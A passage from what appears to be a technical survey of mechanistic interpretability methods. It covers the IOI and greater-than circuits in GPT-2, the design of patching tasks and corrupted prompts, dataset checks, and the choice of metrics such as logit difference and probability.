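Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend the idea of suppression to self-repair in general. They gradually changed the strength of the signal in a component instead of deleting it, and measured how later components responded. A dormant backup would switch on only once the signal was weak enough, whereas a component that always opposes the signal would change in proportion to it. Of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit, seven fitted the proportional pattern, and all seven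 opposed the signal. This counts against Gong and colleagues' view that ablation activates dormant backups, although the other three heads did not fit the pattern.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with three criteria, all based on the logit difference. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over the IOI prompts. They calculated F(C) by ablating every head outside the circuit using the ABC averages. The symbol \ means "without", so C \ K is the circuit with the heads in K also ablated.

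Faithfulness asks whether the circuit scores about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The circuit scored 0.46 less than the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the score. Later researchers found that this percentage depended on how they ablated the rest of the model.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit much of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds only one of them would get a perfect faithfulness result. Completeness tests for this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way:

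|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C

In the example, let K be the circuit that the researcher found. Removing K from C leaves nothing, but M without K still gives the right answer through the other circuit, so the gap is large.

The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that increased the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. These sets mixed several classes of heads. One combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

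Minimality asks whether the circuit contains heads that it doesn't need. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one K

The set K is necessary because a redundant head may matter only after the others are removed. For example, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the three other S-inhibition heads were already ablated. Every head passed, but Wang and colleagues required a change of only 1% of the original score. Two backup heads barely reached this threshold, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also counts changes in either direction, so a head can pass because removing it improves the score, as happens with both negative heads.

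Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no negative or backup heads and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. It had 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, yet its faithfulness gap was smaller (0.1 compared with 0.46), which made it the better explanation by that measure. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. For instance, when they removed its name movers, it had no backup heads to replace them. On the hardest sets, both circuits had similarly large gaps.

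### Repeating the other name

An explanation of a model should predict how the model behaves on new prompts. The circuit finds the right answer by detecting which name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object too. In their example, "Mary had a good day" comes between the sentence introducing John and Mary and the one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The right answer is still "Mary", but both names now appear twice.

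An extra sentence might cause errors for other reasons, so as a control they used the same sentences with the subject's name instead. "John" then appeared three times and "Mary" once.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject in the extra sentence | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object in the extra sentence | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

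The logit difference fell only when the extra sentence repeated the indirect object, which supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repeated names. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that people could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

The result also shows a limit of the three-step algorithm. When both names are repeated, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output. Yet the model still preferred the right name on about 77% of the prompts, so something beyond the algorithm must favour it. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mentions of both names, a pattern their analysis did not cover. Later researchers tested whether the same circuit handles other variants of the prompts.

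### What the task leaves out

To continue an IOI prompt, the model must first predict that a name is more likely than words such as "the", "them" or "his". The task excludes this step by design. Comparing the logits of two names cancels anything that raises both equally, and the ABC prompts call for a name in the same place, so patching from them leaves that information intact. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

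Xu found that different heads can control how often the right name ranks first and how large the logit difference is. In OLMoE, ablating the five heads that most resembled name movers reduced how often the right name ranked first by 18 percentage points. Ablating the five that most resembled S-inhibition heads left that rate almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. A study that used only one of these measures would have missed or underestimated one group's effect.

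The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, because heads alone move information between positions, and they kept every MLP layer working when they tested the circuit. Removing the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the others had little effect, but removing all the others together brought the score down to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore need the MLP layers to perform the task, but Wang and colleagues did not explain what role those layers play.

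The prompts also do not show how specialised the heads are. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and concluded that part of it is a general mechanism for copying one item from a list of options.

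## How to build a task: prompts, answers and checks, from 2023

The Mary and John sentence has one right answer and one obvious wrong answer. Most behaviours do not, so researchers studying them had to decide which tokens to count, which prompts to compare and how to tell whether the model could do the task at all. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) made these decisions for comparing numbers and then set out general rules for making them.

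### The greater-than task

Hanna and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible next token. They drew the noun from a list of 120 nouns for things that last for some time, such as a siege or a pilgrimage. The first two digits of the starting year ranged from 11 to 17, and the last two from 02 to 98.

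Hanna and colleagues excluded every year that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for strings that are common in text, including years in the 20th century and multiples of 100. Because "1700" is always one token in ordinary text, GPT-2 was not trained on "17" followed by "00", and the probability it gives to "00" after "17" reveals little about its ability to compare numbers. The researchers also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right answer and one wrong answer.

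With so many right answers, they could not compare just two tokens. They used two scores, where YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of the number y:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

For the year 1732, the probability difference is the total probability of the numbers above 32 minus the total for 32 and below. The cutoff sharpness is the probability of 33 minus that of 31. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely next token was correct on every prompt.

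The second score, cutoff sharpness, is needed because a model that always answered 99 would have a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Its cutoff sharpness would be zero on almost every prompt. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) seem to have met this problem in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. As they removed more and more components from GPT-2 small, its accuracy on greater-than sometimes jumped abruptly to 100%. They thought this was probably because accuracy counts a constant answer of 99 as right every time.

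For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". If a component normally raises the numbers above 32, replacing its activation with the one from the 01 prompt will make it raise the numbers above 1. Many of those numbers are wrong for the original sentence, so the score falls. A later start year such as 1760 would have worked badly, because the numbers above 60 are also right answers for 1732.

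Using path patching, they found a circuit of seven attention heads and four MLP layers. The heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last three MLP layers make numbers greater than it more likely. To test the circuit, they fed it the original prompts while the rest of the model received the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's, and the cutoff sharpness was 8%, which was better than the full model's. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model favoured the wrong years.

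Hanna and colleagues then tried prompts outside the template. After "The siege started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", GPT-2 small again predicted later years, and the original circuit alone recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. On a list of rising numbers, the circuit recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

The same circuit also produced wrong answers on prompts that call for a smaller number. After "The siege ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right answers are below 32, but the model still predicted numbers above it. It made the same mistake with years BC, which count down. After a short list of random numbers, where any continuation would do, the model mostly chose a number larger than the last one. Yet on "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model repeated 32, using other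 heads and MLP layers.

The template alone cannot distinguish a model that compares numbers from one that tends to count upwards, because both score well on "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to do mathematics.

### Rules for a new task

Hanna and colleagues used this case to draw up requirements for the task, the dataset and the metric. The task should have clearly separate right and wrong answers and need only one run of the model. The model should also be able to solve the task, or at least be wrong in a consistent way, since otherwise there may be no circuit to find. They advise choosing a small task, because a model may use different circuits for different questions in a broad one, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

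The clean prompts should make it obvious what kind of answer comes next, and should represent the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Each corrupted prompt should have the same length as its clean partner, differ from it by only one or two tokens and have a different right answer. It should also be the same sort of question, so that both prompts activate the same circuit. The metric should be continuous and sensitive to small changes, which rules out accuracy.

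Their example is the recall of facts about capital cities. Step by step, a researcher could build the task like this:

1. Choose the behaviour. The model has to name the country a city is the capital of. Many such questions have one-token answers, and one circuit might plausibly handle them all.
2. Write the clean prompt, "Paris is the capital of", with the answer "France". Hanna and colleagues advise against "Paris is in", which does not make clear which fact to retrieve. The model might continue with "the" or "trouble".
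3. Check the answer's token. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a word in the middle of a sentence usually includes the space before it. The right token is therefore "France" with its leading space, and the prompt has to stop straight after "of".
4. Write the corrupted prompt, "Rome is the capital of", with the answer "Italy". Only the city differs.
5. Choose the metric. Hanna and colleagues suggest p(France) − p(Italy). Suppose this is 0.79 on the clean prompt (0.80 − 0.01) and −0.72 on the corrupted one (0.02 − 0.74). If patching a component into the corrupted run raises the score from −0.72 to 0.30, the component carried information about which city the prompt names.
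6. Repeat the experiment with other cities, so that the result does not depend on something peculiar to Paris or Rome.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses a reversed form of the same example. It compares "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Italy is" and scores "Paris" against "Rome". Both versions test knowledge of capitals, but the earlier one goes from city to country and this one goes from country to city, so a circuit that explains one may not explain the other.

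Researchers differ on how many prompt pairs they use. Hanna and colleagues searched for their circuit with 490 prompts and tested it on the full 10,000. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) ranked components in their main experiments by their effect on the logit difference in a single pair of prompts. They also averaged the effects over many variants of each task, and the results were largely consistent.

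### Why the answer is usually one token

The prompt in each of these tasks ends just before the answer token, so a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible answer. The researcher doesn't have to generate text, which usually involves random choices, or judge whether a free-form reply counts as correct. The target also stays fixed when the researcher changes the model's activations.

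An answer longer than one token breaks this last condition. Suppose the right answer is "New York", which the model produces in two runs, one for each token. If a patch changes the first token from "New" to "Los", the second run starts from a different text, and its output no longer shows what the patch did to "York". If the patch leaves "New" in place, "York" is easy to predict from that word alone, so the second score may reveal little about how the model arrived at the city.

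Researchers sometimes reduce a longer answer to a single token. After "The Chief Executive Officer (", the model should write "CEO", with one token for each letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues supplied the first two letters and scored only the third, to make the task comparable with others. Their result therefore doesn't cover how the model predicts the first two letters.

The rule also restricts the content of the prompts. In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda used numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication, because the model splits large numbers into several tokens. Since common strings are more likely to be single tokens, a dataset built this way contains mostly common names, words and numbers. A circuit that handles "Mary" and "John" may not handle a rare surname that takes three tokens. The rule also excludes most of what people use chatbots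 for, such as explanations and computer programs. Researchers later began to extend their methods to such outputs.

García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest using single-token words and a shared template, as in the Mary and John prompts. They note that earlier researchers found the same circuit with different templates.

### Four answer formats

| Task | End of the prompt | Right answer | Wrong answers |
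|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "John gave a drink to" | Mary | John |
| Greater-than | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | Any number up to 32 |
| Python docstring | ":param" | The next argument of the function | The other argument names |
| Multiple choice | "Answer:" | The letter of the right option | The other letters |

A pair of tokens is the simplest format, and it gives a logit difference directly. For two sets of answers, Hanna and colleagues added up probabilities. Zhang and Nanda also tried adding up the logits of the later years and subtracting those of the earlier years. Unlike a two-token logit difference, this score can change when the probabilities don't, because the two sets can differ in size. When the start year ends in 90, there are 9 two-digit numbers above it (91 to 99) and 90 below it (00 to 89). Adding 1 to every logit then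 lowers a score that counts all these numbers by 81, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fixing the average logit removes the ambiguity, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that TransformerLens sets this average to zero by default.

The docstring task has several specific wrong answers. A docstring is a description of a Python function, written inside the function, and it often lists the function's arguments in order. The prompt stops where the next name should come:

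```
def load(self, page, tree, size, port, files, name):
    """open river

    :param size: cold stone
    :param port: glass hat
    :param
```

The right answer is "files", because it follows "port" in the first line. The researchers who designed the task added the extra arguments ("page", "tree" and "name" here) so that a model couldn't find the answer by counting lines or by choosing the only unused name. Counting to the third argument now gives "size", and several names remain unused. Only finding the previous name and taking the one after it still gives "files".

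The small four-layer model they studied chose the right name in 56% of cases, with an average logit difference of 0.5. To calculate the difference, they subtracted the logit of whichever wrong name had the highest logit on each run. This makes the test strict, since the right name must have a higher logit than every wrong name. But the wrong name used can change from one run to the next, so the score doesn't measure movement along one fixed direction in the residual stream, unlike the difference between "Mary" and "John".

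Multiple-choice questions reduce even a long answer to one letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) used them to study Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. The study assumed that the model could identify the text of the right answer, and examined how it found the matching letter. Activation patching still worked at this size and identified a small group of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the letter.

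These heads partly used a signal for an option's place in the list, such as "third item". In an ordinary question the third option is always C, so the prompts cannot show whether a head tracks the place or the letter. When the study replaced the usual labels with random ones, the explanation held only partly. The format also limits what a circuit can explain, because choosing the letter C is different from knowing the capital of Mongolia.

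### The corrupted prompt decides what the experiment finds

Activation patching measures only what differs between two prompts, so a researcher can ask different questions about one clean prompt by changing the prompt it is paired with. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives away a bottle of milk. In the table, the first two names come from the opening clause, and the last is the giver's.

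| Names in the prompt | What has changed | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Nothing (clean prompt) | |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, the first name | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, still the second name | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Both names are new, but the pattern is the same | Where the model represents the names |
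| John and Mary … Alice | No name appears twice | How the model uses the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names are new and none appears twice | All the components involved |

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what an experiment on factual recall traces. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a corrupted prompt about the Louvre shows how the model identifies the landmark. An Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, and leaves recall of the fact largely unaffected. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" shows how the model selects which fact to recall.

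Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when a researcher is still looking for components, because such changes show what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The results hold only for the prompts used, so a circuit confirmed on a narrow set of prompts may fail on a wider one.

The replacement words need care too. One experiment on the docstring task replaced "param" with "arg", which seemed equivalent. The model turned out to treat "param" in a special way, so the patch captured a property of that word as well as the property being traced.

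### Noise or a different word

Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject of each fact instead of writing corrupted prompts. Zhang and Nanda tested whether this choice affects the results.

Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers, and patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. When they added noise to the subjects, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. When they swapped the subjects instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. This makes the peak weaker evidence for where a model recalls facts than it first seemed, though Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that it was an illusion.

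On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the choice of method by assuming that noise makes effects look more concentrated.

Zhang and Nanda found evidence in the Mary and John task that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the question. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the giver's name with the other name, the heads attended to the new right answer, as normal. When they added noise to the giver's name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

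They then restored the signals from the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers. On a scale where 1 is the clean score, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The head's attention pattern largely disappeared when its input was noisy.

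On the greater-than task, replacing the start year with 01 identified four heads that Hanna and colleagues had already included in their circuit. Adding noise instead identified a mostly different and much less clear set of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise, because with slightly less noise the model can still answer correctly. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever possible and using noise only when no word of the same length and type exists.

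Which word to swap mattered as much as whether to use noise or swapping. When Zhang and Nanda changed the giver's name, they detected at most one of the three name movers, but up to three of the four S-inhibition heads. When they kept the giver and replaced the first two names with random ones, they detected all three name movers and both negative heads using the logit difference, but none of the S-inhibition heads.

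Changing the giver alters which name is repeated, a signal the S-inhibition heads use, while changing the first two names alters the names that the name movers copy. Either swap alone would have suggested a smaller circuit than the one Wang and colleagues described, so Zhang and Nanda advise trying swaps of different words.

### Checks before the first experiment

A badly built task can still produce a neat ranking of components. CircuitKIT, the toolkit described by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore tests a dataset before it searches for a circuit. It gives a green, yellow or red verdict and suggests a fix for each problem. A yellow verdict warns of noisy results, and a red one means that the data are unsuitable. Its core checks include these:

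| Check | Problem it can catch |
|---|---|
| Each answer is a single token | The score covers only part of the answer |
| The model is right often enough | There may be no mechanism to find |
| The logit difference gives a clear signal | Small random changes look like large effects |
| The answers are balanced | A component that always favours one answer seems to solve the task |
| The clean and corrupted prompts have equal length | Patching compares unrelated words |
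| No pair appears twice | The dataset is smaller than it looks |
| The method of corruption keeps the length it promises | Some pairs slip out of alignment |

Equal prompt length matters because many methods subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one at each position. If one prompt has an extra token near the start, position 6 might hold "store" in one prompt and "the" in the other. The difference between their activations then mixes the change under study with the difference between two unrelated words. By default, CircuitKIT discards pairs of unequal length, but it can also add neutral tokens to the shorter prompt.

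A strong signal matters because the normalised patching score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted results. With logit differences of 4 and −4, a random change of 0.1 moves the score by about 0.01. With logit differences of 0.1 and −0.1, the same change moves it by 0.5. When the toolkit tests a finished circuit, it marks a result as invalid if the gap is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

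CircuitKIT can also write corrupted prompts automatically, for instance by swapping a person or place for another of the same type. Seth and colleagues distinguish changes that alter the answer from changes that preserve it, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence. A circuit search needs changes that alter the answer, because otherwise there is nothing to contrast between the two prompts. Changes that preserve the answer are useful later, to test whether a circuit still works when the wording changes. The toolkit has 16 built-in tasks, but it does not search for an instruction-following circuit, because instruction-following prompts have no natural corrupted version.

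Prompts can pass all the listed checks without representing the behaviour, because the checks cover only the form of the data and the model's scores. A researcher still has to look for shortcuts, such as always answering 99, and read some of the model's most likely continuations. Hanna and colleagues did one such check by removing the final "17" from their prompts. The model still gave 89% of its total probability to valid ways of continuing the date, so the rest of the sentence was enough to prompt a later year without those two digits.

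### Discarding the prompts a model gets wrong

After checking accuracy, researchers often remove every prompt on which the model fails, because patching cannot show how a model recalls a fact that it gets wrong. For their arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts, each with two solved problems before the unsolved one, and discarded those on which the model's most likely next token was wrong. Meng and colleagues had likewise kept only facts that GPT-2 XL could already recall.

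But the remaining prompts are no longer a fair sample of the task. When the object in a Mary and John prompt is "the keys", for example, GPT-2 small rarely produces the right name as its first word. Discarding failures by that standard would remove almost every prompt about keys, and researchers would learn little about those prompts from the circuit found on the rest. Filtering also keeps lucky guesses, and it gives each model a different dataset, which makes models harder to compare. Accuracy on the filtered prompts is always 100%, so researchers need to report accuracy on the unfiltered prompts.

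Filtering for correct answers also removes the evidence about why a model fails. It would remove the prompts about something that ended in 1732 and started in an earlier year, because GPT-2 small consistently completed them with later years. Hanna and colleagues could study these prompts because their rules allow behaviour that is consistently wrong, and the errors showed that the greater-than circuit switches on when it should not.

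## Which metric to use: logit difference, probability and rank, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Meng and colleagues scored their experiments on GPT-2 XL by the probability of the correct answer, while Wang and colleagues scored theirs on GPT-2 small by the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. Both metrics usually rise when a model does better on a task, but in 2023 Zhang and Nanda found that the choice between them can change which parts of a model an experiment picks out. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda compared the common metrics and said they trusted the logit difference most, although it can also mislead.

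### Five metrics on one prompt

The three-token example from the first section shows how the metrics relate. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the logits are 5 for "Mary", 4 for "the" and 2 for "John". In the table, z is a logit, p is a probability and Z is the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary.

| Metric | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(Mary) − z(John) | 3 |
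| Logit | z(Mary) | 5 |
| Probability | p(Mary) = exp(z(Mary)) / Z | 0.71 |
| Log-probability | ln p(Mary) = z(Mary) − ln Z | −0.35 |
| Rank | 1 + the number of tokens with a higher logit than Mary | 1 |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has rank 1.

In a patching experiment, the effect of a patch is the metric's value in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run. For the logit difference (LD), researchers often divide this effect by the clean run's LD minus the corrupted run's LD, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The normalised effect is usually between 0 and 1, but it is negative if the patch makes the model favour the wrong answer more than it did in the corrupted run, and above 1 if the patched run has a higher LD than the clean run.

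A single token's logit is the simplest metric, but its zero point is arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary. In the example the average is 3.67, which leaves 1.33 for "Mary", and adding 100 to every logit would not change this result. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of the errors models make with balanced parentheses, instead divides the correct token's logit by the highest logit. This ratio still depends on the zero point. If the correct token has a logit of 2 and the highest is 5, the ratio is 0.4, but adding 100 to both changes it to 0.97.

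### The same change from different starting points

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of "Mary". The first two rows of the table show how each metric changes when that logit starts at 5 and when it starts at −1. In the third row, the component adds 2 to the logits of both names. The logits of the other tokens don't change.

| Change | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability | Rank |
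|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" rises from 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 | −0.35 to −0.05 | 0.71 to 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| "Mary" rises from −1 to 1 | −3 to −1 | −5.13 to −3.17 | 0.006 to 0.042 | 3 to 3 |
| Both names rise by 2 | 3 to 3 | −0.35 to −0.09 | 0.71 to 0.91 | 1 to 1 |

The component does the same thing in the first two rows, raising the logit difference by 2 each time. The probability rises by 24 percentage points in the first row and by less than 4 in the second. The log-probability rises by almost 2 when "Mary" is unlikely but only by about 0.3 when "Mary" is already the top token. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation. The rank doesn't change in either row, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the component's effect at all.

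The third row can count for or against the logit difference, depending on the question. Zhang and Nanda imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head matters for the prediction, but they argue that it does not belong in an explanation of how the model chooses between two names. The head scores as helpful under the probability and the single logit, but not under the logit difference.

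Heimersheim and Nanda show the metrics changing at different layers in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they moved the patch through the layers, the correct answer's rank jumped around layer 15, where its logit overtook those of the last competing tokens. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference produced a sharp jump in probability. The log-probability levelled off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18. The choice of metric would therefore probably change which layer looked decisive, from layer 15 with rank alone to layer 17 with probability alone.

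Rank and accuracy are also misleading when many components each contribute a little, because the component that happens to push the answer into first place gets all the credit and the others seem unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against these metrics while searching for components, but consider them suitable for testing a finished circuit to see whether the model still gets the answer right.

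They also argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer, because its components add to the residual stream. Their example is a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On the Mary and John prompt, it raises the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability varies. With the logits from the example, lowering "John" from 2 to 1 raises the probability of "Mary" by less than 2 percentage points. If "John" starts at 5, level with "Mary", lowering it to 4 raises the probability by 15 percentage points.

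As they acknowledge, this argument does not hold for a component whose output depends on the existing logit difference. The negative heads in GPT-2 small are probably such components, since they suppress a name that earlier layers already predict.

### Dividing the logit difference between components

Because the final residual stream is a sum, researchers can divide the logit difference between the components that produced it. Let c₁ to cₙ be everything added to the stream at the last position, which means the token's embedding and the output of every attention head and MLP layer. Let s be the number by which the final layer norm divides the sum, and let d be the difference between the two names' lists in the unembedding matrix, u(Mary) − u(John). Then

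LD = (c₁ · d) / s + (c₂ · d) / s + … + (cₙ · d) / s

Each term is one component's direct contribution. If one head contributes 2, another −0.5 and everything else 1.5, the logit difference is 3. In GPT-2 small, the fixed term that favours "John" is added to these contributions.

The method is called direct logit attribution, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) derive it from the same sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers can also add up the terms in groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) does this by layer and finds that layer 9 of its model makes the largest positive contribution.

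Probability cannot be divided in this way. The softmax raises *e* to the power of the whole sum, so the amount one component adds to the probability of "Mary" depends on what all the other components add, including what they add to the logits of unrelated tokens.

The formula treats s as a fixed number, but layer norm calculates s from the residual stream, so s can change when a component changes. Suppose the sum before rescaling is 12 in the direction d, and s is 4. The logit difference is 12 / 4 = 3, and the formula gives a head that supplies 4 of the 12 a contribution of 4 / 4 = 1. If removing that head also lowers s to 3.2, the logit difference becomes 8 / 3.2 = 2.5. The head's real direct effect is then 3 - 2.5 = 0.5, half of what the formula gives.

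McGrath and colleagues follow the usual approach of fixing s at its value in the original run. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this causes. On 1,000 passages of ordinary text, they compared each attention head's attribution with the change in the logits when they removed the head's output from the final sum. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the size of the real effects.

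Baroni and colleagues then replaced the changing value of s with a constant in every layer norm, one at a time, and briefly retrained the model to adapt. The error fell to 0%, compared with 58% in a model that had the same amount of retraining but kept its layer norms. The altered GPT-2 models predicted text nearly as well as the originals, although they were overconfident. The error figures are for the logit of the correct token, so the error for a difference between two logits could be larger or smaller.

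Even an exact attribution covers only the direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) divides the total effect of a patch into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through later layers. In the Mary and John circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend, so direct attribution would greatly underestimate their effect. Patching one of these heads and letting the rest of the run proceed measures both parts.

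Direct attribution can also suggest a wrong interpretation. If a component mainly affects a later head, multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix shows only a side effect, according to *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). That study first applies the later head's weights to the output. It criticises many other studies for skipping this step and judging the result by whether it looks plausible.

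*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared the two approaches on a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. Circuits built from the heads with the highest direct attributions were consistently larger than those found by patching, which suggests that many of their heads were unnecessary. But the size of these circuits depends on the attribution cut-off, which the study had no principled way to set.

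### Two experiments scored with both metrics

Zhang and Nanda first compared probability and the logit difference on factual recall. Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact while it processes the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers at every position in the prompt. They then divided the sum of the effects at the subject's last token by the sum at its middle tokens.

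| Corrupted prompt | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corrupted prompt has a different subject, the last token seems more than four times as important as the middle tokens if the metric is probability, but only slightly more important if it is the logit difference. When the prompt is corrupted with noise instead and the metric is the logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. Zhang and Nanda found that the metric also changed the results for other group sizes and in GPT-J.

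These ratios show that the concentration at the last token depends heavily on the metric, but they do not establish where the model recalls the fact. Probability responds exponentially to the logits, so it may have turned a moderate advantage for the last token into a large one. But the logit difference excludes components that raise both cities' logits equally, and some of those could help the model recall a location.

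The second comparison used 500 Mary and John prompts. Zhang and Nanda replaced the giver's name to make each corrupted prompt, patched one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with the logit difference, but only 10.7 with probability.

Probability missed the head because it cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. The effect of a patch is

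p patched − p corrupted

so no patch could have an average effect below −0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the threshold for a negative head at 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To reach it, a head would have had to remove almost all of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which is about three-quarters of the largest possible reduction but still not enough.

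To test this explanation, Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the corrupted prompts with unrelated ones. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, so a negative effect could hardly lower it further. Probability now missed both negative heads, while the logit difference still detected them. When they used noise instead of a different name, the probability of the original answer was 0.13, and probability detected both heads.

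This limit matters most when researchers patch clean activations into a corrupted run, as Zhang and Nanda did. In the clean run, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of about 49%, so the metric can move in both directions. But on tasks where the clean probability is close to 100%, removing a harmful component can hardly raise it.

With noise, probability also missed more of the helpful heads than the logit difference did. It detected none of the three name movers and two of the four S-inhibition heads, while the logit difference detected one name mover and three S-inhibition heads. When the corrupted prompts had a different giver, the two metrics detected the same number of each. Zhang and Nanda recommend avoiding probability in general. They consider KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions for all tokens, a reasonable choice for finding circuits.

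### How a broken model can look half repaired

The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 5 and "John" has 2 in the clean run, and the corrupted prompt swaps these values. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is then 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The table shows three patches that each bring the corrupted run's difference to 0.

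| Run | Mary | the | John | Logit difference | Normalised effect | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 2 | 4 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A patch raises "Mary" | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| A patch lowers "John" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
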